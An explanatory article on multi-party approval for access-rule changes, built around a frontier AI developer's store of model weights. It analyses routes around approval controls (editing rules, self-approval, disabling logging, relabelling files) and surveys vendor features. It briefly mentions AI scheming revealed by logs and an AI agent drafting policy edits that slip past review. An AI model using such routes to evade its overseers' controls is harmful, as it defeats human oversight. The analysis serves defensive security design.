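# Requiring stronger approval for access-rule changes than for ordinary access

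## Access rules, and the people who can change them

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which system or data. Organizations record their decisions as access rules, and software checks those rules whenever somebody tries to open a file, run a program or query a database. A hospital's rules might let doctors prescribe medicine but let pharmacists only dispense it. The rules are stored data, and somebody must be able to edit them when staff leave or systems change. Organizations usually give that power to a few administrators.

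An organization can therefore require two people to approve any access to a sensitive system, yet still let one administrator change that rule alone. Whether changing the rule should require stronger approval than opening the system is partly a technical question and partly a question of who gets a veto.

### A rule for a store of model weights

Take a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. It keeps the weights of its newest model in a storage system. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. The company has written this rule for the store:

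1. Members of the group "weights-readers" may open the store and copy from it.
2. Each opening needs the agreement of one of the five people in the group "weights-approvers", other than the person asking.
3. The nightly backup program may read the store without anyone's agreement.
4. The storage administrator may edit this rule and the membership of both groups.

A permission is one particular form of allowed access. Line 1, for example, lets people copy the weights but not overwrite them. A role is a set of permissions attached to a job rather than a named person, and the "weights-readers" group works as one. A grant gives somebody a permission, in this case by adding their name to the group. Line 3 is an example of an exception. A top-level administrator is an account above the storage administrator that can change settings for the whole organization, including who the storage administrator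 is.

The weak point is line 4. Acting alone, the storage administrator can delete line 2, join "weights-readers", copy the weights and put line 2 back.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Answering that means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change the record of who may change that record, and so on up. They thought the arrangements for changing permissions mattered at least as much as the permissions themselves.

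The chain has to stop somewhere, and their glossary describes two ways to organize it. Under "hierarchical control", each authorization is governed by another, which produces a tree, and whoever is at the root can reach everything below. Under "self control", each authorization contains its own list of who may change it. Line 4 is a weak form of self control because its list has only one name. If the company rewrote line 4 so that any edit to the rule, including line 4, needed the approvers' agreement, the rule would be self-protecting. Its approval requirement would also cover attempts to change or remove it.

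### Using, granting and changing

There are three acts to distinguish: using access, granting it under the existing rule, and changing the rule. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), an early formal account of roles, makes the difference fairly exact. It defines RA(s) as the set of roles that a person s may take on, AR(s) as the role s is currently using, and TA(r) as the set of transactions open to role r. A person s can carry out transaction t only if AR(s) is in RA(s) and t is in TA(AR(s)).

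An engineer who copies the weights with an approver's agreement uses access and changes neither RA nor TA. A manager who adds a new hire to "weights-readers" grants access, which changes RA for one person. An administrator who lets "weights-readers" overwrite the weights as well as copy them changes TA, which affects everyone in the role. Because the condition is "only if" rather than "if", further restrictions can apply on top of the role. Line 2 is one such restriction, and deleting it is a rule change even though RA and TA stay the same.

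Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected the contents of roles to stay fairly constant while membership changed as people joined, transferred or left. If that holds, requiring stronger approval for rule changes would affect the less frequent changes and leave routine membership changes alone. However, they gave no counts to support this expectation. They also left the same system administrator in charge of both defining roles and assigning people to them.

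Later work added rules for who may grant access. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) gives an example in which a manager, Bob, may make any full-time engineer a project leader, and a human-resources employee, Carol, may make anyone full-time. Alice is a part-time engineer, so Bob can promote her only after Carol makes her full-time. No rule changes and each grant is within the granter's authority, but Alice ends up with a role that neither Bob nor Carol could have given her alone.

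From here on, "ordinary access" means using a permission or receiving one under the existing rules. A "rule change" means creating, editing, suspending or deleting an access rule, or adding an exception to one.

In practice, granting access can be hard to distinguish from changing an access rule, mainly because of groups. Adding a researcher to "weights-readers" grants access. Adding someone to "weights-approvers" looks the same on the screen, but it changes who can give the second approval. An administrator who adds an obliging friend or a spare account to that group can be sure of approval before requesting it. Adding someone to the approvers group, or to any group that the rule exempts from approval, should therefore be treated as a rule change, even if the software labels it a grant.

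People whom nobody thought of as administrators of the sensitive system can also gain access to it. In Microsoft's example, a company assigns a powerful administrative role to an ordinary group, and an email administrator who can edit groups could join that group and gain the role. Microsoft therefore allows such roles to be assigned only to specially marked groups, whose membership fewer people can manage.

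Software can sometimes keep the two acts apart. In Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs software across many machines, a role lists what its holders may do, and a separate "binding" lists who holds it. *Using RBAC Authorization*, part of the Kubernetes documentation, explains that nobody can switch an existing binding to a different role. A company can therefore let a team leader manage who is on the list without letting the leader decide what those people may do. But if the list names the approvers, a leader who manages it still controls the approvals.

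Other tools use broader categories. *Access levels in policy summaries*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions into levels such as reading, writing and "permissions management", and advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include permissions management. This separates using access from controlling it, but puts granting access and changing the rules in the same category.

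### What a second person adds

Line 2 is an example of multi-party approval, which some sources call multi-party authorization. It is a technical requirement that at least one person besides the requester agree before an action takes effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in an early post on securing frontier models that such control should cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying them. It compared this to a vault that needs two people with two keys. In the design it described, nobody has standing access to the critical systems, and an employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason.

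The approval threshold is how many of the people entitled to approve a request must do so. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* uses the usual notation, M approvals out of N approvers. The weights store has a threshold of 1 of 5. Two people take part in each opening, but only one of them approves it.

Raising M, the number of approvals required from a group of N approvers, makes collusion harder but allows fewer absences to block work. A requester outside the group needs M willing or careless approvers to misuse the approval route. Work stops once N − M + 1 approvers are out of reach, which means all five under a 1-of-5 rule but only two under a 4-of-5 rule. If the missing approvers are also the only people who can change the threshold, the result is a lockout, in which nobody can complete a needed change. Organizations guard against lockouts with emergency access, or break-glass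 access, a prepared way to act without the usual approval when waiting would do serious harm. Raising N instead makes more approvers available, but it also gives a dishonest requester more people to try.

The numbers also don't measure whether the approver understands the request. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task. An approver who accepts a configuration file they can't read would satisfy line 2 but not that definition.

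Multi-party approval is easy to confuse with a stronger login. Microsoft lets customers mark certain operations, including edits to the policies that govern logins, as "protected actions". An administrator who attempts one must first pass an extra check, such as a phishing-resistant login, but no colleague has to approve it. The check gives better evidence that the person is the administrator, which helps against a thief with a stolen password but doesn't prevent administrators from misusing their own access.

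Even against the thief, this defense has the same weakness that line 4 shows in another product. *Use Protected Actions to Stop Attackers Hard-Deleting Entra ID Accounts* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) points out that the defense fails if the attacker has enough control to edit the policy that requires the stronger login, unless the company also protects edits to that policy.

### What a frontier developer stands to lose, and to whom

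The model's weights are the obvious target. RAND, a US research organization, calls them the crown jewels of an AI company because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and because a thief who has them can abuse the model almost without restraint. If someone copies the weights while line 2 is changed, restoring the line the next morning does not recover the copy.

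Models without safeguards are a separate asset to protect. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but some staff work with versions that have few such guardrails. A person with access to one of these versions can get dangerous help by asking for it, without stealing anything. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, suggests offering such models only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or requiring several people's permission.

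Logs need protection as well. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should at least record all internal use of their frontier models, analyze the records and follow up on worrying patterns. Logs are useful even to a company that trusts its staff completely, because they may reveal scheming by the AI itself. A rule change that switches off logging may look like routine maintenance, since it doesn't take weights or query a model, but it removes the evidence of later activity.

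Saltzer and Schroeder argue for two keys because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise the information, a passage Shostack quotes in full in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. Those three correspond quite closely to an honest mistake, a stolen account and a dishonest employee, any of which could lead to a bad access-rule change. A frontier developer has to add a leader acting alone to that list.

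Staff and contractors with privileged access may misuse, steal or maliciously alter internal models, possibly together with a foreign government or a criminal group, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI secrets, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice said he stole thousands of pages of confidential information. The verdict concerned stolen documents rather than changed access rules, so it shows that the motive to steal exists, but not how often a thief would change access rules to do it.

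An outsider who takes over the storage administrator's account gains line 4 along with the account's other permissions. Even an honest administrator and alert approvers can't help if the attacker can remove the approvers from the process.

People who change access rules can accidentally grant access they didn't foresee. The Kubernetes documentation warns about wildcards, entries that permit every action on every resource, because the old rule automatically covers any new type of resource added later. It also explains that if administrators could assign a different role to an existing list of people, they might do so without checking that everyone on the list should have it. Mistakes in rules can expose a great deal to people who never asked for access, whereas a mistake in ordinary access usually exposes one thing to one person.

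**The leader acting alone.** A chief executive can have line 4 changed without knowing how it works, because the storage administrator reports to somebody who reports to the chief executive. Forethought expects that executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to the strongest models on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and that employees would find it hard to refuse. This is a forecast about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, not a record of incidents. Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also raises the concentration of power inside AI companies and misuse by insiders without outside oversight. Requiring a second approver offers the least protection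 in this case, since the leader may be able to pressure both people.

### Three views of what to do about line 4

One view is that changing an access rule should require more approvers than the access it governs, and that this requirement should be just as hard to change. A second view relies on guardrail policies, organization-wide limits that apply whatever permissions local administrators grant, so that changes within those limits need no extra approval. A third view would keep approval light and focus on detecting and reversing bad changes quickly, on the grounds that heavy approval causes delays, lockouts and workarounds, such as staff sharing accounts or requesting broader permissions than they need.

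## The case for a higher bar on rule changes

An attacker who wants one file will take whichever way in needs the fewest accomplices. The bypass argument turns that into arithmetic. Let *a* be the number of people it takes to open a system, including the person who asks. Let *r* be the number it takes to change the access rule. Let *m* be the number it takes to change the approval rule, the part that decides whose agreement a rule change needs. The smallest group that can get in is then

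min(*a*, *r*, *m*)

or the lowest of the three numbers. A group of *a* people can ask and approve in the usual way. A group of *r* people can rewrite the access rule so that one of them may enter alone. A group of *m* people can cut the number needed for a rule change to one, after which one of them rewrites the access rule and goes in. The later steps need nobody new, so the first step fixes the size of the group.

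In the weights store, *a* is 2 (a reader and an approver), while *r* and *m* are both 1 because the storage administrator can edit the whole rule, including line 4. Suppose the company starts requiring two approvers for each opening, which raises *a* to 3. The table shows what happens next.

| People needed to open the store (*a*) | To change the access rule (*r*) | To change the approval rule (*m*) | Smallest group that can get in |
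|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With *r* and *m* still at 1, the company has slowed every opening and gained no protection against its storage administrator. Raising *r* alone doesn't help, because the administrator can lower it again first. The smallest group grows to three only when all three numbers reach 3.

In the last row, raising *r* and *m* to 5 changes nothing, since three people can still open the store in the ordinary way. The bypass argument therefore supports requiring at least as much approval for rule changes as for access, but gives no reason to require more. *Multi-party Approval*, from the cloud data company Snowflake, likewise tells customers to set requirements for the rule on approval settings that are "at least as strong as your other rules".

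A company often uses one approval rule for many systems, and it has to set that rule by the most closely guarded of them. If three systems take two, three and four people respectively to open, the lowest safe value for a shared *r* and *m* is 4, which is more than two of the three systems need for access. Requiring a shared approval threshold to be at least as high as every system's access threshold therefore puts it above the access threshold of most of them.

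Organizations should also count people rather than approvals. By default, Snowflake lets requesters who are on the approvers' list count their own approval, so a minimum of two approvals can involve only two people when the requester is on the list, but involves at least three otherwise.

### What a count of people misses

The formula wrongly treats everyone as interchangeable. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for analyzing high-risk automated systems, separates the authority to decide under the current rules from the authority to change thresholds, accepted identities and limits. Someone who can change the rules can't necessarily carry out the action itself, but may be able to change the "sufficient coalitions", the groups that could together bring the action about.

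Listing the groups that can get into the weights store shows more than the minimum number of people alone. With *a* at 3, a reader plus two approvers can get in. With *r* at 3, so can any three administrators, even if none of them is a reader or an approver. Raising *r* to 5 leaves the minimum at three but rules out every group of three or four made up only of administrators. This helps if the company has less reason to trust its administrators than its readers and approvers, or if administrators' accounts are easier to steal.

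The formula also assumes that people who change a rule can give themselves access. If the software stops them from ever using the access they control, they need an accomplice who can use it, so getting in through a rule change takes *r* + 1 people. This adds some protection without requiring more approvers.

### From "at least as high" to "higher"

Somebody who only wants to copy the weights won't organize a five-person rule change when a three-person opening would do. A strictly higher bar has to be justified by harm that a rule change can do and a single opening can't, or by its low cost. Both can go into one inequality. Over a year, an extra approver is worth having when

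*B* × *d* × *L* > *n* × *c*

where *B* is the number of harmful requests that would otherwise go through, *d* is the chance that the extra approver stops one, *L* is the loss each would cause, *n* is the number of requests of all kinds, and *c* is the cost in delay and attention of putting one request to the extra approver. Nobody will know these values precisely, but the inequality shows what each argument for a higher bar needs to be true.

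The most common argument is that one edit can allow many accesses. An approved opening lets one reader in once, whereas deleting line 2 removes the check on every future opening by every reader, so *L* is larger for the edit. But this holds only if the later openings add much to the damage. In a store with one extremely valuable model, the first copy does nearly all the harm, so *L* is about the same for an opening and an edit. The sensible response in that case is to raise *a* as well, and *r* then only has to match it.

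Some rule changes are narrow. An exception that lets one test program read one folder for an afternoon exposes less than an approved bulk copy of the whole store. Breadth is therefore a good reason to set the bar for each change by how much access it opens, rather than to set one bar for all changes.

A related argument is that a changed rule stays in effect until somebody notices it, whereas ordinary access ends when the session closes. Reversing the change may not take effect immediately, either. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalog of safeguards, warns that after an administrator removes a user from a group, the system might not cut off access until the user next tries to open the object. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem in the hardware of 1975. To save time, their design loaded permissions into fast registers, and later changes to the access list didn't affect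 permissions already loaded.

For secrets, the argument from duration can count against a higher bar for rule changes, because reversing a change doesn't recover a copy of the weights. Duration matters more when harm accumulates, as when someone uses a model without safeguards for months. If rule changes expire automatically unless someone renews them, they differ much less from ordinary access.

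Someone who can change a rule can also hide the access that the change allows. The storage administrator who puts line 2 back afterward leaves a rule that looks untouched. Saltzer and Schroeder considered recording break-ins instead of strengthening prevention, but noted that computer systems rarely did this because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of tampering. This is probably the strongest reason for a higher bar, since an ordinary reader can't hide their access this way.

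How easily a rule change can be hidden depends on where the logs are kept. If the data store sends a record of each rule change to a separate system that the store's administrators can't alter, a rule change may be easier to spot than ordinary access, because there are fewer rule changes to look through. But someone with ordinary permission to delete log files can hide misuse without changing any rule, so a company that worries about concealment should require the same stronger approval for deleting logs.

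Rule changes are also rarer than ordinary access requests, so requiring an extra approver for them takes less time overall. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 ordinary requests and 20 rule changes a year, where each extra approval takes half an hour, an extra approver would add 2,500 hours of work a year for ordinary requests and 10 hours for rule changes. If both kinds of request carry the same total expected harm per year, each hour of extra approval covers 250 times as much expected harm when spent on rule changes.

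This reasoning is sound for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't make more attempts when the company makes more legitimate edits. It fails for honest mistakes. If a fixed share *s* of rule changes contains a harmful mistake, then *B* = *s* × *n*, and *n* cancels from both sides, leaving *s* × *d* × *L* > *c*. This condition doesn't depend on how rare the changes are, because fewer edits mean both fewer approvals and fewer mistakes to catch.

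Rule changes may not be rare. A research company that sets up new storage for every project might edit rules several times a day. Requiring an extra approver then takes far more time and probably stops fewer bad changes, since people who see many similar requests tend to look less closely at each. Even when changes are rare, some can't wait. For example, cutting off an intruder's account may require a rule change. NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of two-person approval where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

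For a single store of weights, requiring the same approval for rule changes as for ordinary access provides most of the protection. A higher bar makes most sense for changes that affect many systems or could disable the logging of later activity, provided the company makes such changes rarely enough to review them properly.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "separation of privilege" supports requiring two keys for access, but it doesn't settle whether changing access rules should require more approval than ordinary access, though people sometimes cite it for that. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the right command, and both involve using access rather than changing the rules.

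Saltzer and Schroeder found self control, in which each access list names the people who may change it, too absolute. If a key member of the finance department falls ill, that person's manager may have no way to give a colleague temporary access to the budget file. Hierarchical control solves this by letting higher-level administrators change the list, but Saltzer and Schroeder objected that the use of this higher authority "is completely unchecked".

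Outside computing, they observed, powerful people usually face some check. A savings bank manager may pay out on a lost passbook, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. A police officer may search a house, but needs a warrant. Their equivalent for computers was the "prescript", an extra field attached to an access list. Whenever somebody with the necessary permission tried to change the list, the system would look up the field and do one of the following:

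1. nothing;
2. log who made the change;
3. delay the change for a day, as a cooling-off period;
4. hold the change until another person attempted the same one (the "buddy" system);
5. hold the change until a specific designated person gave a signal (the "court order").

Under the buddy system, changing the list takes two people (*r* = 2), while reading the file still takes only one person on the list (*a* = 1). The smaller of the two numbers is still 1, so the bypass argument can't be the reason for the higher bar. The prescript makes sense as a check on administrators who aren't on the list and could otherwise get in without anyone's help. It doesn't justify adding ever more approvers, since logging and delay are listed as alternatives. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" acknowledges that existing and proposed systems had not developed the idea very well.

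David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) describes a model for keeping fraud and error out of business records. Users can change important data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Somebody must certify that each program does what it should. Only the person who certifies a program may change the list attached to it, and that person may not run the program.

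Clark and Wilson thus separate the people who control access from the people who use it, but don't require a larger number of people to control it. A lone certifier can't misuse the data but can add a friend to the list. The route through a rule change therefore takes two people, which is the *r* + 1 case with *r* = 1. This would still be the weaker route if ordinary access took three people. The rule-change route would take only one person if the certifier could add a second account of their own. Clark and Wilson also require the list of who may run what to satisfy the company's separation of duties.

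NIST's catalog includes a similar separation under "mandatory access control". People with access to information may not pass it to unauthorized people, grant their privileges to others or change "the rules governing access control". The organization can exempt named, trusted people from any of these limits, so someone can still edit the rules. Under the looser "discretionary access control", a person with access may be free to change the rules too. The catalog also has an option that blocks access to security settings, including access lists, except when the system is safely out of operation, such as during maintenance. This makes an access list harder to change than to use, without adding any approvers.

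Two other controls require dual authorization, meaning that two people must approve an action. AC-3(2) applies this to privileged commands or other actions that the organization selects. NIST describes it as a defense against insider threats and suggests rotating the duty among different people to make collusion harder. CM-5(4) requires dual authorization for implementing changes to system components and information that the organization selects.

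A company could apply AC-3(2) to opening the weights store and CM-5(4) to editing the store's access rule, so that each would take two people. Neither control requires or recommends more people for the edit. The catalog therefore offers a way to meet the "at least as high" standard but doesn't directly support a strictly higher one.

Under the CM-5(4) guidance, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, the two people who authorize a change must also have the skill to judge whether it correctly implements what the organization approved, and they are accountable for the result. The skill requirement suits rule changes, because someone approving one has to foresee everything the new rule will allow, while someone approving ordinary access considers one person and one reason. If that foresight is the main difficulty, better-qualified approvers would help more than additional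 ones.

Both controls are also optional under FedRAMP, the US government's program for authorizing cloud services. FedRAMP publishes baselines, the sets of controls that providers at each level must meet. Its *Access Control (AC)* lists AC-3(2) under no baseline, and its *Configuration Management (CM)* also lists CM-5(4) under none. Every baseline does include the basic control CM-5, which requires providers to define, approve and enforce restrictions on who can change a system, but a single authorized administrator could satisfy that requirement.

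### Who approves changes to the approval rule?

A skeptic can object that the whole scheme never ends. If changing the access rule needs approval, so does changing the approval rule, and so does changing the rule about changing the approval rule. Write *m*₁ for the number of people needed to change the approval rule, *m*₂ for the number needed to change the rule above it, and so on. The smallest group that can get in is

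min(*a*, *r*, *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃, …)

Adding another level can lower this number or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Each new level gives attackers another target, so adding more levels doesn't solve the problem.

The usual reply is to make the approval rule self-protecting. Then *m*₂ and every later number equal *m*₁, so the minimum depends only on *a*, *r* and *m*₁. The rule is circular, but software can still enforce it by checking each proposed edit against the current version and installing the new version if the edit passes. Some products already do this, and Snowflake requires it.

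This reply also limits the demand for a strictly higher bar. A company can make *r* higher than *a*, and *m*₁ higher than *r*. But when a rule covers changes to itself, changing it takes the same number of approvals as the rule requires, so at the top level the company can only demand a bar that is "at least as high". If it insisted on a strict increase at every level, a team of five that needed three people at one level would need four at the next and five at the one after, and would then run out of people.

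A self-protecting rule isn't necessarily a good one. Someone has to write the first version before any rule constrains them. Saltzer and Schroeder faced this problem at the root of their tree of access controllers, where the system had to treat the creation of the first controller as a special case because no earlier controller existed to regulate it. If one administrator picks all the original approvers, a self-protecting rule makes that choice hard to reverse.

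The higher bar also covers only changes that the software recognizes as rule changes. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* lists other ways to change who can act, including firmware updates, key replacement and credential recovery. A help-desk worker who can reset an approver's password may be able to impersonate that approver, whatever the rule requires.

A subtler way to get around a rule is to change a file's label. Suppose the company's rule covered every file labeled "frontier weights" instead of naming the store. Anyone able to remove that label from a file could then exempt the file without editing the rule. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on AI agents in shared data systems, points out that tools that compare the old and new versions of a policy miss this kind of edit because the two versions are identical. In the case it examines, an AI agent has no authority to change permissions,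 but it writes material that an authorized person then adopts. Requiring several approvers doesn't help much if none of them notices what the draft would do.

There is also no general method for finding every such route. Computer scientists use the term "safety question" for whether a given person could ever get a given permission. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites the result that this is undecidable in the general model of protection, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every possible system. Later models made the question answerable by restricting how permissions can change, for example through roles and limits on who may assign them. A company with a simple, restricted system may be able to list every route. Otherwise, the minimum it calculates is the size of the smallest group it has found, and the true minimum may be lower.

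Even with every route covered, a self-protecting rule can cause a lockout if too many approvers leave or lose their accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder noted a similar danger with self control, which could accidentally produce an object that nobody could access. The remedy is emergency access, but this adds another way in. If using it takes *e* people, the formula becomes min(*a*, *r*, *m*, *e*). Snowflake, for instance, allows its support staff to intervene after a formal ticket when approvers are unavailable or a faulty policy has locked out legitimate administrators. If one administrator could deceive the support staff into approving such a ticket, both *e* and the minimum would be 1.

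## How cloud approval features protect their own settings

Several large software vendors now build multi-party approval into their products. Customers who use it need to know how many people it takes to turn it off. This number is *m* in the bypass argument, and it depends largely on the vendor's design.

AWS offers the feature for a few cloud operations, and Snowflake offers it for an account's security settings. Microsoft includes it in Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' phones and computers. Google includes it in Workspace, its email and office suite. Google Cloud also has a tool for temporary permissions that customers can use for a similar purpose.

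### What needs approval

AWS (2025) launched its multi-party approval feature in June 2025 for only one service, AWS Backup, which keeps copies of customers' data. AWS (2026) extended it to a payment-encryption service in April 2026. In late May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* still listed protected operations for only those two services. Backup customers can require approval before anyone opens a route into an isolated vault to restore data from it, and payments customers can require it before anyone imports a root certificate, which the service uses to check whether later keys can be trusted.

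That list doesn't include editing a guardrail policy (AWS calls it a service control policy), although loosening one can expose far more than opening one vault. It also doesn't include reading files in ordinary cloud storage, so a company that kept its model weights there couldn't use the feature to enforce line 2 of the weights-store rule, let alone protect line 4.

On August 4, Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) announced a feature covering 13 kinds of operation that change security settings rather than use data. They include granting the most powerful administrative roles, turning off multi-factor login, and editing the policies that control how and from where people log in. The list doesn't include letting an ordinary role read or overwrite another table, so one administrator can still edit many of the access rules for the data itself.

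Intune customers can protect eight kinds of resource, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*. These include remote wiping of devices, changes to roles, and the approval rules themselves, which Microsoft calls "access policies".

Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* lists 15 protected settings in Workspace, such as two-step login, account recovery and calendar sharing. Google handles changes made on the administrators' website separately from changes that programs make through an API. If a customer requires approval for single sign-on changes on the website but not through the API, there is a second route to the same setting, and the easier route determines *r*.

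### From request to change

Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Multi-party Approval is now generally available*, tried the feature on a trial account with one user to make requests and another to approve them. The test went as follows:

1. The requester, who held the account's top administrative role, tried to edit a network policy, a list of the internet addresses from which users may connect. Snowflake blocked the command and returned a request number.
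2. The requester submitted a written reason, and the request appeared in the approver's queue.
3. The approver opened the request, saw the operation, the requester and the reason, and voted to approve it.
4. The requester ran the same command again, and this time it worked.

Kawabata then tried a slightly different command with another range of addresses, and the earlier approval didn't cover it. Because the approval applies to one exact command, a dishonest administrator can't get approval for a small exception and then make a large one. However, the requester has three days after approval to run the command, and circumstances may change in that time so that the change is no longer sensible.

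According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the system first checks whether the requester has permission for the operation. If so, it opens a 24-hour approval session and emails the approvers. As soon as enough of them approve, the system carries out the operation without further action from the requester. It uses the requester's permissions, provided the requester still has them, so approval is an extra condition and doesn't grant new permissions.

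An approver who doesn't answer within 24 hours counts as having rejected the request. In a 3-of-5 team, the operation needs three approvals within a day, whether the other two approvers object or just don't answer. AWS advises against using the feature for operations that can't wait.

In Snowflake, a single vote against a request ends it, so every approver has a veto, even over a request to remove that approver from the list. An attacker who took over one approver's account could reject each attempt to remove it, and the company might need Snowflake's emergency route. AWS ends a session early only when enough approvers have voted the same way, according to its *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*. One hostile member of a 3-of-5 team therefore can't block the other four.

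Intune and Workspace both require approval from one other administrator, and unanswered requests expire after three days. Workspace shows the approver the current and proposed settings side by side and makes the change once the approver agrees. Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests. Microsoft suggests that people with urgent requests contact approvers directly, which also makes it easy for a dishonest requester to choose the least careful approver.

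Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* describes a different mechanism. A lien is a marker that stops anyone from deleting a project. The tutorial covers projects that hold backups. The customer takes away people's standing permission to remove liens and lets them borrow it when they need it, rather than having Google Cloud intercept attempts to remove a lien. An engineer requests the permission and gives a reason, and a security lead approves the request. The tool then grants the permission for a limited time, such as an hour, and withdraws it automatically.

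This works only if the customer finds everyone who already has the permission. The old "Owner" role includes it by default, so an overlooked owner could remove the lien without approval. Approval also lets the engineer remove any lien in the part of the organization that the arrangement covers while the permission lasts, rather than run only one exact command. Google Cloud recommends setting up the arrangement for a whole folder of projects.

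### Who counts as the second person

By default, Snowflake counts the requester's own vote toward approval. This is most harmful if a customer lowers the minimum from two approvals to one, because a listed administrator, or anyone who has taken over that administrator's account, can then approve their own requests without anyone else.

Kawabata set up this weaker configuration and found that the requester could run the blocked command after submitting a reason, without casting a vote. Kawabata cautioned that the result might not generalize, because an earlier approval for an identical command may still have been valid. Either way, the setup didn't provide an independent check.

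Turning self-approval off can prevent administrators in a small team from getting their own requests approved. The simplest sample policy in Snowflake's *CREATE MULTI PARTY APPROVAL POLICY* lists two administrators and uses the default minimum of two approvals. With self-approval on, either administrator can propose a change and the other can agree to it. With it off, neither could collect two approvals for their own request, so a third person would have to propose any change. A company that wants approvers to be independent of requesters needs to list more approvers.

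A more elaborate sample in the same documentation has the weakness identified in the bypass argument. It requires three approvals for changes to encryption keys and network settings and doesn't count the requester's vote, so each change takes four people. The rule that protects the policy itself lists only two administrators and uses the default settings. If either of them holds the role needed to edit the policy, the two can agree to lower the other requirement to one approval, so two people are enough to change the encryption keys. The sample doesn't follow Snowflake's advice to make the rule on approval settings at least as strong as the others.

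Intune never lets administrators, including global administrators, approve their own requests. AWS sets higher minimums, requiring at least three approvers on a team and approval from at least two of them (*Update an approval team*). AWS's backup documentation also advises that nobody should be both requester and approver.

All these products count accounts, however. If one person controls two administrator accounts, Intune's requirement for a different account doesn't guarantee a different person.

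### Turning the requirement off

Snowflake's mandatory self-protecting rule covers both editing the approval policy and detaching it from the account. Because of this rule, Kawabata needed the second user to approve the new policy before trying self-approval during the test, and needed another approval to restore the safer policy afterward.

In AWS, an administrator chooses the original approvers and the approval threshold. Once every invited approver has accepted, the team becomes active and, in AWS's term, "self-protecting". After that, the administrator can only propose changes to the members or the threshold, and the team must approve them. Deleting an active team also requires the team's approval, according to AWS's *Delete an approval team*.

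If the team agrees to add members, the new people have another 24 hours to accept, and the whole update fails if any of them declines. The existing team keeps working in the meantime. These safeguards don't prevent three members of a 3-of-5 team from voting to remove the other two, but three members could already approve any protected operation.

Even if the approval team itself is protected, an administrator could disconnect it from whatever it guards. AWS therefore requires the current team's approval before a payments customer can detach it, and does the same for backup vaults. According to AWS's *Disable Multi-party approval*, a customer must also delete every team before turning off the whole feature, so the approvers have a say in that decision too.

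Google Workspace appears to have no such protection. A super administrator (the highest Workspace role) can turn off the approval feature by unticking a box. Google mentions no second approval for this, and the box isn't among the 15 protected settings. If Google's instructions are complete, a lone super administrator could untick the box, turn off two-step login for the whole company and tick the box again, which makes *m* equal to 1.

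The Workspace feature is still useful against less powerful administrators, who can't change its settings. It may also catch a super administrator's mistake, since someone making a mistake has no reason to turn off the check first. But it offers little protection against a malicious super administrator or an attacker who has taken over such an account.

The arrangement for project liens depends on administrators in a similar way. Setting it up requires the power to change role assignments and create the approval route. Someone who keeps that power could give themselves the lien permission directly, or change the route so that it no longer requires approval. Google Cloud describes no second approval for deleting the route either, though deletion alone wouldn't let anyone remove a lien.

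Microsoft's Entra protected actions require a stronger login rather than a colleague's approval, so *r* and *m* both stay at 1. Combining them with Intune's approvals makes sense, because a second approver adds little if an attacker can steal that person's account as easily as the first person's.

### Lockouts and the ways out

Missing approvers cause a company more trouble when the approval requirement is harder to remove. AWS considers approvers inactive if they have not responded in two or more sessions or if their accounts no longer work. The remaining approvers can vote to replace them if there are still enough to reach the threshold, so the company has to notice the problem before too many are inactive.

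AWS introduced test approvals in March 2026 (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*). An administrator sends the approval team a practice request to see who responds. AWS recommends doing this every 90 days. A successful test shows that approvers are reachable, though not that they would examine a real request carefully.

When a team can no longer reach its threshold, AWS's *Troubleshooting* directs the customer to open a ticket with AWS Support. The ticket must describe the effect on the business and include an updated list of approvers. AWS staff, who take no part in ordinary votes, then review the case and decide whether the customer may recover the team.

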